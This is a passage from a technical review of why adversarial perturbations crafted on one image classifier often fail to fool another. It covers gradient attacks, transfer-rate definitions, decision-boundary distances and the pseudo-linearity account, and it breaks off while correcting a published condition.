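# Why adversarial examples fail to transfer between models: explanations from decision boundaries, gradients and learned features

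## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer or fail to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record, and the object-recognition network GoogLeNet then classified it as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also requires, as part of the definition, that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a human. Attacks therefore limit the size of the perturbation.

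Adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were made for, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An attacker computes the perturbation on one model, called the source model, and then tries the result on another, called the target model. If the target model also errs, the example has transferred. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can compute the perturbation on a substitute. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, fooled the commercial image service Clarifai.com this way, without knowing its model or training data.

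Many adversarial examples fail to transfer, however. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a standard iterated attack to perturb 1,000 images against ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the altered images, but ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, misclassified only 7.5%.

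An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. In the 2016 experiments of Liu and colleagues, between 61% and 95% of untargeted examples transferred, depending on the pair of models, but targeted examples computed on a single source model almost never produced the chosen label on another. The same researchers got a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer by computing each perturbation on several source models at once. Targeted attacks still take more computation, and the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues allows them 300 iterations, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

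### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks rely on the loss L(x, y), a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct label y for the input x. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the input to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes as that pixel's value increases.

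The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. The formula follows from a linear approximation, in which a small perturbation η changes the loss by roughly η · ∇ₓL. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, this product is greatest when every entry has size ε and the sign of the matching gradient entry. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε, so a perturbation too small to notice can have a large effect when the input is high-dimensional. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label.

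Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original input. The attack may begin at a random point inside that region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times on single images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and arrived at almost the same loss every time. The perturbations themselves were far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. A source model therefore has many very different perturbations that harm it about equally, and nothing in the formula favours those that would also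 harm another model.

### Representation, readout and decision boundary

For a task with two classes, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, write a classifier as

f(x) = w · φ(x) + b

All the layers of a network except the last, written φ, turn an input x into a vector of numbers φ(x), called the representation. The last layer turns this vector into a score f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where the weights w are called the readout and b is a constant. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the decision boundary is the surface in input space where f(x) = 0. With more than two classes, each class has its own readout, and the decision boundaries are where the two highest scores tie.

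By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to the input is J(x)ᵀw, where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the representation φ. The gradient depends on both the readout w and how φ responds to each pixel, so two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary image and still have gradients that point in different directions. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients for the same input. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

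FGSM and PGD both add a perturbation to the input x. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call these data-space attacks, as opposed to representation-space attacks, which add a perturbation to φ(x) inside the network.

### The transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the source model and also fool the target model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines it as a conditional probability. With S for the source model, T for the target model and x′ for the altered input, the untargeted rate is

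P[ T(x′) ≠ y | S(x) = T(x) = y and S(x′) ≠ y ]

A targeted attack transfers only if both models assign x′ to the class the attacker chose. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already limited their test inputs to those that met the same three conditions: the source model classifies the original correctly, the target model does too, and the altered version fools the source model.

The condition on the target model excludes errors that the attack did not cause. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear model with very heavy regularisation on adversarial examples that they had computed on a small neural network. The linear model misclassified 21.1% of these examples, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The perturbations had not raised its error rate, so counting the 21.1% as transfer would be misleading.

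Counting only the images that fool the source model separates an attack's strength from its ability to transfer. Wang and colleagues instead report the target model's error on all altered images, whether or not they fooled the source. FGSM, computed on ResNet-50, produced error rates of 49.2% on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on VGG-16, another convolutional network. More images fooled the target than the source, and a transfer rate based only on images that fooled the source could not show this. Of the images that fooled ResNet-50, the share that also fooled VGG-16 could be anywhere between about 8% and 100%. The iterated attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. Because nearly every image fooled ResNet-50, the share for this attack must be between 36% and 37%.

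A joint probability counts the cases where both models classify the original image correctly and the adversarial version fools both. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny rejects this measure because it depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works on the source, which makes comparisons between settings unreliable. The conditional rate does not have this problem, but it tests each pair of models on a different set of images. Liu and colleagues avoided that difference by using 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly, though such images may be easier than average.

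Studies still differ in which examples they count. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) keeps only inputs that the target model classifies correctly, but it doesn't require the attack to succeed against the source model. An attack that fails on its source model therefore counts against transfer. This works for studying how exposed a detector is, but less well for explaining why transfer fails.

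### A step too short and a step in the wrong direction

Two linear classifiers can show how an adversarial example fools one model but not another. Let φ(x) = x, let the source and target models have weight vectors w_S and w_T, each of length 1, and let c = w_S · w_T be the cosine between them. For linear classifiers, c is also the gradient alignment. Suppose both classifiers correctly place an input in the positive class with a score of 1. This score is the margin, and it equals the input's distance to each decision boundary because the weight vectors have unit length.

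The attacker moves the input a distance ε straight towards the source's boundary, so that x′ = x − εw_S. The new scores are

f_S(x′) = 1 − ε  and  f_T(x′) = 1 − cε

The source errs once ε exceeds 1. If c is positive, the target errs only once ε exceeds 1/c. Suppose c = 0.5, which puts 60° between the weights, and ε = 1.2. The source's score falls to −0.2 and the target's to 0.4, so only the source errs. A longer step in the same direction would have transferred, since any ε above 2 fools both models. If c = 0, the target's score stays at 1 however far the input moves, so no step along w_S transfers. If c is negative, the attack pushes the input further into the correct class on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise say that a successful perturbation needs a positive dot product with the target's gradient and enough length.

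A limit on perturbation size blurs this distinction in practice. With c = 0.05, the target errs only when ε exceeds 20, which is twenty times the distance to the source's boundary, and an image altered that much may no longer count as an adversarial example. If the target's margin is m instead of 1, the threshold becomes m/c. With c = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the target errs at 0.8, before the source does, so every example that fools the source transfers. If the roles are reversed and the attack follows w_T, it fools the model it was built on at 0.4 but needs a step of 2 to fool the other. Transfer between two models can therefore be much easier in one direction than in the other, even though c is the same in both.

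Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and a longer step does not always make an adversarial example more likely to transfer. Liu and colleagues searched along fixed gradient directions for the smallest perturbation that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They had to try one length after another, because the lengths that work for a single image can form several separate intervals. They found a transferable example for every test image, but for some the root-mean-square change reached about 80 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

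Changing the number of steps in an attack changes both the direction and the length of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that going from one step to ten, with the same limit of 16/255 per pixel, doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered VGG-16's error from 54.6% to 36.5%. Plausibly, repeated steps follow details of the loss that are specific to the source model. But FGSM, the one-step attack, also moves every pixel by the full amount, while in the iterated attack a pixel whose gradient changes sign ends up short of the limit. We therefore can't determine from this comparison alone how much of the loss in transfer comes from a worse direction and how much from a smaller perturbation.

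### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. They trained a source network and a second network with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network with the same layer sizes as the source on the other half. They computed the smallest perturbations they could find that made the source network misclassify every test image, and tested the altered images on the other two networks. They then enlarged the perturbations without changing their direction, and used random noise as a control. The table shows the share of altered images that each target network misclassified; the error on unaltered test images was about 2%.

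| Change to the test images | Target trained on the same half, other layer sizes | Target trained on the other half, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation, average size 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same adversarial perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Most of the examples that failed to transfer to the target trained on the source's data failed because the perturbation was too small. The smallest perturbation that fools the source moves an image just past the source's decision boundary, and a modest extension in the same direction moved nearly all the images past the target's boundary too. Direction mattered, since noise of the same size had almost no effect. On the target trained on other images, 57% of the enlarged examples still failed to transfer, and the experiment does not show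 whether a larger perturbation would have worked. These are very small networks from 2013, but Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern on large ImageNet models three years later. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 fooled the source but transferred poorly, while larger ones transferred well.

The 2013 results also include a clear case of one-way transfer. A network with two hidden layers misclassified 2% of the examples computed on a linear classifier, while the linear classifier misclassified 28.9% of the examples computed on that network. The linear classifier's ordinary error rate of 6.7% accounts for only part of the 28.9%.

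Goodfellow and colleagues also examined whether a target model that is fooled chooses the same wrong class as the source. They took MNIST examples that fooled a deep network and gave them to softmax regression, a simple linear classifier. It chose the deep network's wrong class for 54.6% of all the examples and for 84.6% of those it misclassified, which implies that about 65% transferred. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored patterns and is much less linear, misclassified about 29% of the examples and chose the deep network's wrong class in 54.3% of those cases. Goodfellow and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers fitted to the same data. Later work on pseudo-linearity starts from this hypothesis.

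### Three accounts of failed transfer

In the account of Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation transfers to accurate models that are pseudo-linear, meaning that a given shift of the input moves the representation mostly along the line between the class means. It may fail on models that lack this property. Ilyas and colleagues began the second account in 2019, and Waseda and colleagues extended it in 2022. It explains transfer by non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. In this account, examples transfer when two models use the same non-robust features in the same way, and otherwise fail or cause a different mistake. Wiedeman and Wang proposed in 2021 that transfer depends on linear feature correlation, which is how well linear regression can predict one network's features from another's, as measured by R². They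 proposed that transfer fails where this correlation is low.

In terms of the two linear classifiers, all three offer reasons why c might be small, and none is mainly about margins. Gupta and colleagues read Tramèr, Waseda, and Wiedeman and Wang as arguing, to some extent, that transfer fails because the models' internal geometry is misaligned. Gupta and colleagues themselves think this misalignment matters mainly for representation-space attacks.

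## How close the decision boundaries of different models lie

Every adversarial example has crossed a decision boundary of its source model. If the target model's boundary lies at about the same distance in that direction, a perturbation that goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second too. If the target's boundary lies much further out, the example does not transfer. Tramèr and colleagues were the first to measure how close the boundaries of different models lie, in 2017, and *RobustBlack* (2024) still lists similar decision boundaries first among the explanations of why adversarial examples transfer or fail to.

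Two linear classifiers with equal margins have close boundaries exactly when their gradients are aligned. Two deep networks, however, can have boundaries at similar distances from an image while their gradients point in quite different directions.

### How many directions lead across the boundary

A target model might misclassify an image under a single perturbation by coincidence, so Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of one image fool the source model, and how many of these also fool the target. The count estimates the dimension of the region of adversarial inputs around the image, which they call the adversarial subspace. Two models' subspaces are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions.

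The count follows from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, γ the rise in loss that is enough to cause an error, and ε the greatest permitted length of a perturbation, where length ‖·‖ means the ordinary Euclidean norm. A perturbation rᵢ succeeds if rᵢ · g ≥ γ. Dividing rᵢ by its length gives a unit vector uᵢ with

uᵢ · g ≥ γ/ε

If k such vectors are perpendicular to one another, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of g's components along them add up to at most ‖g‖². Hence

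k(γ/ε)² ≤ (u₁ · g)² + … + (uₖ · g)² ≤ ‖g‖²

and so k ≤ (ε‖g‖/γ)². Rounded down to a whole number, this limit is also attainable, because an attacker can turn a set of k perpendicular vectors until g makes the same angle with each. The only other limit is the number of input dimensions. Lemma 1 of the paper states the result as 1/α² rounded down, which agrees with the derivation if α = γ/(ε‖g‖). The text that applies the lemma prints this ratio upside down. Read that way, more directions would succeed as the required rise in loss grew, which cannot be right.

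If a full step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times the required amount, there are 25 mutually perpendicular directions, each about 78° from the gradient, along which a full step raises the loss by just enough. The required rise, γ, is unknown in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that produced the most misclassified perturbations.

On MNIST, with perturbations of length up to 5, an average of 44.28 directions per image fooled a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next. Of these, 24.87 (56%) also fooled a deeper fully connected network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24 (15%). A single step along the gradient transferred more often, at 95% for the fully connected pair and 68% for the convolutional pair. The boundary account predicts a gap of this kind, because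 perturbations that barely fool the source model will often stop short of the target's boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions. These fooled the fully connected source model in 99% of cases and its target in 89%. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%. The perturbations were presumably mixtures of the directions with positive weights, since reversing a perturbation that raises the loss would normally lower the loss. A positive mixture lies at least as close to the gradient as the marginal directions, which may be why the convolutional target erred on 63% of the mixtures but only 15% of the single directions.

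The same study also searched for perturbations within the region around an image where the fully connected source network is exactly linear. This method can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step can, but only 17% of them transferred. For 70% of the images, no perturbation that fooled the source also fooled the target.

### Minimum distance and inter-boundary distance

To measure closeness directly, Tramèr and colleagues moved inputs along straight lines and recorded where each model changed its answer. Let d be a direction of length 1. With S and T again standing for the source and target models, the minimum distance is

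m_d(S, x) = the smallest t > 0 for which S(x + td) ≠ S(x)

and the inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' minimum distances along the same line:

|m_d(S, x) − m_d(T, x)|

A step of length t fools the target once t reaches m_d(T, x), provided that the line does not cross back into the correct class. Going past the source's boundary by the inter-boundary distance is therefore always enough. It may be further than necessary, because the inter-boundary distance is an absolute value and doesn't show which boundary comes first. If the target's boundary is nearer, every example that fools the source transfers, however wide the gap.

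The measurements covered three models (a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network) and three kinds of direction. A legitimate direction points from an image to the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial direction points to an adversarial example computed on the source model, and a random direction points to a randomly drawn input that the model puts in another class. On MNIST, the boundaries were nearest in adversarial directions and furthest away in random ones. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In the legitimate direction, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the image, and the other two models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The same pattern held on DREBIN, a collection of Android programs labelled as malicious or harmless.

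Legitimate and random directions are not chosen to exploit the source model's weaknesses, so agreement in them indicates that the models divide up the input space in a similar way more generally. The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the source, the inter-boundary distances in adversarial directions were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that its training method, which fits a separate classifier for each digit, had changed the problem that the attack was solving.

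Tramèr and colleagues then repeated the measurements with an adversarially trained target network, meaning one whose training data included adversarial examples. The boundary of the undefended source lay 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average inter-boundary distance rose from 0.32 for an undefended target to 0.63 for the adversarially trained one. Since 1.64 and 0.63 add up to 2.27, a perturbation of length 5 overshoots both boundaries on an average image. They concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary roughly where it was and mainly damaged the gradients that a direct attack relies on.

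However, a length of 5 is generous, at three times the minimum distance and a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.7 would still have fooled the source on an average image but often failed on both targets.

Later adversarial training has moved the boundary much further from the images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255 per pixel. The altered photographs fooled that network every time, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Even PGD run directly on the adversarially trained network succeeded on only 32.2% of the images, so for most images its boundary apparently lay beyond the attack's reach. Damaged gradients in the ordinary network cannot explain the failure to transfer.

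### Aligned boundaries and perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues studied five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They plotted each network's decision regions around a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient direction as one axis and a random direction perpendicular to it as the other. All five networks classified the image correctly only within a central area, and the outlines of the five areas nearly coincided. Each area was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a step along that gradient soon took the image out of the correct class for the other networks as well.

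The gradients of different networks were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04 for each pair (angles of roughly 88° to 89°). Random directions in an input space of about 150,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the alignment was better than chance but very weak. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights.

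The alignment of the gradients at the original image is evidently a poor guide to where the target's boundary lies. If the networks were linear with equal margins, a cosine of 0.02 would mean that the target needs a step 50 times as long as the source does. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, were enough to fool the source networks, so the targets should have needed changes of 60 or more. But a single gradient step with a change of about 23 produced errors on 75% to 93% of the images, depending on the pair. The plot, which covers only one plane through one photograph, is consistent with this. Moving against VGG-16's gradient at first makes the correct answer more probable, but it still reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction.

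Some of these errors are not caused by shared boundaries. Random noise of about the same size made the five networks misclassify between 14% and 33% of the images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that perturbations as large as 16/255 can damage an image's content and so lower the accuracy of many models, even if those models have no weak direction in common.

The small perturbations, with a change of 1.2 to 1.6, fooled the target model in at most 16% of cases. The plot suggests that one reason is a small hole of misclassified points inside VGG-16's correct region that the other networks lacked. An adversarial example in that hole has crossed a boundary that exists only in VGG-16.

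Targeted attacks depend on where the regions of the wrong classes lie, and these regions matched less well between networks. Far from the original photograph, the five networks assigned different labels to the same points, and so did the three ResNets among them. Targeted examples from an iterated attack on one network produced the chosen label on another in 0% to 4% of cases, and enlarging the perturbations did not raise this rate. One-step attacks rarely produced the chosen label even on the source network. No network's plot contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes, so for nearly every choice of label, the plane contained no point that the network classified that way.

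Adversarial examples built against four networks at once made the fifth output the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. For one such attack, Liu and colleagues plotted the region that each network assigned to the chosen class. The regions of the four source networks matched closely, and ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a much smaller region with nearly the same centre.

The networks agreed more often just outside the correct region. All three ResNets first misclassified the anemone fish as an orange. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted example computed on VGG-16, they assigned it the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases, although there were 999 possible wrong classes.

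Untargeted attacks also transfer to newer networks more often than targeted ones, though both do so at lower rates. In the 2026 experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 fooled a newer convolutional network and two vision transformers on an average of 6.2% of images. The targeted version never produced the chosen label on any of them. The best of the six attacks designed for transfer had success rates of 71.9% when untargeted and 11.7% when targeted.

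### Whether overall similarity explains anything

Two models' decision regions can be compared by checking how often the models predict the same class across many planes in input space. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) did this for CIFAR-10, using 500 planes, each through three training images, and 2,500 points per plane. Two ResNet-18 networks with different random starting weights agreed at 83.7% of the points. Agreement was 80.9% for VGG-19, 75.1% for a vision transformer and 66.5% for an MLP-Mixer, a network built without convolution or attention. Convolutional networks of different designs also had similar regions, while those of the transformer and the Mixer were clearly different.

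Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that the similarity of two models' decision boundaries does not determine whether a given example transfers. If an adversarial example x′, made from an input x, fools the source model, x and x′ lie on opposite sides of one of the source's boundaries. The example transfers if and only if x and x′ also lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries. How well the two models agree elsewhere is irrelevant to that example, and a different choice of test images could give the same pair of models a very different transfer rate. Katzir and Elovici add that similarity is symmetric, whereas the transfer rate can change when the source and target swap roles.

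They trained 101 networks of the same design on the same data, with only the random starting weights differing, then computed adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other 100. On MNIST, the average transfer rate was 8%, and the target made the same mistake as the source in 2% of cases. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 networks, the figures were 36% and 23%. Somepalli and colleagues found 80.9% agreement between VGG-19 networks on the same dataset, so networks can have high overall agreement even when well under half of adversarial examples transfer between them.

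The low transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. Katzir and Elovici used a method that moves along the source model's boundary and returns points very close to it. An example on that boundary transfers only if the target model's boundary is nearer in the same direction. The target's boundary will usually be further away, because the attack looks for directions in which the source's is unusually near. The distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured suggest that extending the same perturbations modestly would have raised the rates considerably. Katzir and Elovici did not try this, so their results show how rarely minimal perturbations transfer but do not establish how far apart the boundaries are.

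Katzir and Elovici also conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular example will transfer, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest otherwise. An example fooled 36% of the 100 target models on average, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across examples. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 48 points, so most examples must have fooled either a large majority of the targets or very few of them. An attacker who trained several such networks could probably tell the two groups apart. This would work less well against an unfamiliar type of model. When Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST examples on random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average transfer rate was 74%, but an example's rate there had a correlation of only 0.24 with its rate on neural networks. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Levy,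 Amit and colleagues, again including Elovici, took up the more modest task of ranking examples by how likely they are to transfer.

The argument from definition counts against overall similarity as an explanation, but not against the minimum distance of Tramèr and colleagues, which is measured for one image in one direction. That measure is also compatible with asymmetry, because swapping the two models changes the direction of the attack, and the distances along the new direction can be quite different.

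### How well directional distance predicts transfer

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, report results that can test the measure. They took the first step of several attacks on Inception-v3, a convolutional ImageNet network, and measured the distance to each target's boundary in that direction, in change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. They also report how often the full multi-step attacks fooled the same targets. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, SI-FGSM averages gradients over rescaled copies, FI-FGSM disrupts the features that matter most to the source, and their own BF-FGSM averages gradients from 20 points on the source's boundary. In attacks with momentum, each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps.

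| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v4: distance, success | Inception-ResNet-v2: distance, success | ResNet-152: distance, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 38.9, 48.3% | 39.1, 38.2% | 35.8, 31.8% |
| BF-FGSM | 21.2, 64.2% | 19.2, 59.1% | 21.8, 48.4% |
| SI-FGSM with momentum | 27.7, 69.6% | 26.9, 68.6% | 25.9, 62.2% |
| FI-FGSM with momentum | 24.7, 84.7% | 24.9, 80.1% | 26.2, 71.8% |
| BF-FGSM with momentum | 21.2, 88.9% | 19.2, 88.8% | 21.8, 85.1% |

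Among attacks of the same kind on the same target, a shorter average distance to the decision boundary nearly always goes with a higher success rate. The one exception is on ResNet-152, where FI-FGSM succeeds more often than SI-FGSM despite a slightly longer distance. Distance is much less useful for comparing targets. DI-FGSM's distance is shortest on ResNet-152, but its success rate is also lowest there. The average can mislead because success depends on how many images have a boundary within the permitted limit, and that number can differ between two targets with the same average.

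Momentum does not affect the first step of an attack, so the distances measured along that step are the same for BF-FGSM with and without momentum. But momentum raises BF-FGSM's success rate on ResNet-152 from 48.4% to 85.1%. Measuring along the first step therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a complete attack transfers.

In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), the source model was a student network trained to reproduce the outputs of several teacher networks. One-step attacks on the student transferred well, but PGD, an iterated attack, transferred less well from the student than from the teachers combined. In plots of the decision regions, the student's boundary enclosed a small, almost circular area around the image, while the teachers' regions were large and irregular. The paper attributes the weaker transfer to PGD moving further from the image, into parts of the input space where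 the student never learned the teachers' boundaries. That would require PGD to have had a larger perturbation limit, because a one-step sign attack moves at least as far under an equal limit per pixel.

It is also unclear how much the minimum distance adds to the transfer rate itself. Suppose an attack takes one straight step, and the target's prediction never returns to the correct class after leaving it along that line. The target then misclassifies an image exactly when its minimum distance is no greater than the step length, so the share of such images is the attack's success rate on the target. To find the distance, a researcher must run the target model on perturbed inputs along the same line, which amounts to carrying out the transfer attack at many step lengths. The distance therefore does not explain why such an attack transfers or fails to transfer.

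The distance distinguishes a step that was too short from one in the wrong direction, which a single transfer rate does not. In the figures of Zeng and colleagues, the first step's distance is also related to the success of a complete attack. This is an empirical finding, since the later steps could have gone in other directions.

Explaining failed transfer would require predicting where the target's boundary lies in adversarial directions without testing those directions. Closeness in legitimate directions is one candidate predictor, but three models are too few to test it, and the support vector machine's boundary was unusually far from the others only in adversarial directions. Gradient alignment at the image did badly on ImageNet, and alignment is only slightly better at the boundary. Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.016 between Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 at the original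 images, and 0.023 when they averaged gradients from 20 boundary points. Tramèr and colleagues looked instead at the data and each model's representation of it, and proved a theorem about when a shift between the class means fools a model.

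## The pseudo-linearity account

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so a perturbation that pushes one image towards its decision boundary does the same to every other image of that class. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave almost linearly around ordinary inputs, and that networks trained on the same task are sensitive to similar directions. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues formalized part of this idea in a theorem about how a network's representation responds to a shift between the class means.

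### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument on how people build networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Both are exactly linear except where they switch between pieces, and designers favour them because nearly linear functions are easier to optimise. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the sign of a maxout network's gradient, the scores of the ten classes changed almost linearly with step length, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of step lengths.

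"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" accounts for transfer by also assuming that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data. Such a classifier generalises well, so its weights would be roughly the same whichever sample it was fitted to, and networks that resemble it would share its adversarial directions. Perturbations in these directions can greatly increase error. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% misclassified 99% of the images after every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in a direction set by the sign of its weight.

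The pseudo-linearity account of transfer assumes that networks learn similar weights, because linearity alone would not produce transfer. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes proofs that networks with random, untrained weights are approximately linear and have adversarial examples close to most inputs. But if the weights of two such networks are drawn independently, the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a small step that makes one misclassify an input will hardly affect the other.

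The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that softmax regression often predicted the same wrong class as a deep network, but they acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that transfer. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were nearly perpendicular, which counts against the assumption. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still cites that work as showing that the explanation fails for ImageNet models.

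More recent measurements also complicate the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robustly trained ImageNet models depart from local linearity about a hundred times less than an ordinary model does. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that leading robust networks stay close to their linear approximation, even in adversarial directions. A nearly linear network can resist small perturbations if its gradient is small compared with its margin. Robust networks also seem to share more of their weaknesses with each other. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the similarity of two models' adversarial sensitivity was near zero for ordinary classifiers but consistently positive for robust ones. Attacks also transferred more often between the robust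 models.

### A shift between the class means

The theorem of Tramèr and colleagues concerns a perturbation that depends only on the data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let δ be half the difference between the mean input of the positive class and the mean input of the negative class. The perturbation is

r = −yε · δ/‖δ‖

Every positive input moves a distance ε in the direction from the positive mean to the negative mean, and every negative input moves the opposite way.

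For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b, multiplying the score by the label y = ±1 gives a signed score, which is positive when the classification is correct. If the two classes are equally common, the signed score averages w · δ over the data, where δ is half the difference between the positive and negative class means. Shifting each input by −yεδ/‖δ‖ lowers every signed score by ε(w · δ)/‖δ‖. If w · δ is positive, the average reaches zero when ε = ‖δ‖, which is a small perturbation when the class means are similar.

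A network applies its readout to the representation φ(x), so the effect of r depends on where it moves φ(x). Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class means of the representation. The movement splits into two parts:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αδ_φ + βq

Here q is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length, and its direction can vary between inputs. The number α measures movement along the line between the class means, and β measures movement perpendicular to it. A positive input whose representation starts at its class mean would reach the midpoint between the means if α = −1 and β = 0.

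If φ is linear, r moves the representation exactly along δ_φ, so β = 0 and −yα = ε/‖δ‖. Tramèr and colleagues call φ pseudo-linear in r if it comes close to this, meaning that r moves the representation far towards the other class and only slightly sideways. Pseudo-linearity therefore depends on the data and the representation, not on the readout.

The readout enters through the cosine of its angle with the class-mean difference:

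Δ = (w · δ_φ)/(‖w‖‖δ_φ‖)

The average signed score is ‖w‖‖δ_φ‖Δ, again for equally common classes. With s for the cosine between w and q, the shift changes an input's signed score by

‖w‖‖δ_φ‖(yαΔ + yβs)

Without sideways movement, the average falls to zero when −yα averages 1. Sideways movement can raise the signed score if the readout happens to be sensitive to it, so in the worst case α has to be larger to compensate. Writing E for the average over the data, the published condition is

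E[−yα] ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E[|β|]

If this holds and Δ is much larger than the model's ordinary error rate, then by the theorem the shifted inputs fool f "with non-zero probability". The theorem guarantees some errors but no particular error rate, because a minority of inputs with strongly negative scores can bring the average to zero.

### An error in the published condition

The factor (1 − Δ)/Δ comes from a step in the appendix, which takes s to be at most 1 − Δ. That limit is too low. If the readout is scaled to length 1, its component along δ_φ is Δ, so by Pythagoras's theorem its perpendicular component has length √(1 − Δ²). When q points along that component, s equals √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.6 this is 0.8, while the appendix allows only 0.4. The condition should read

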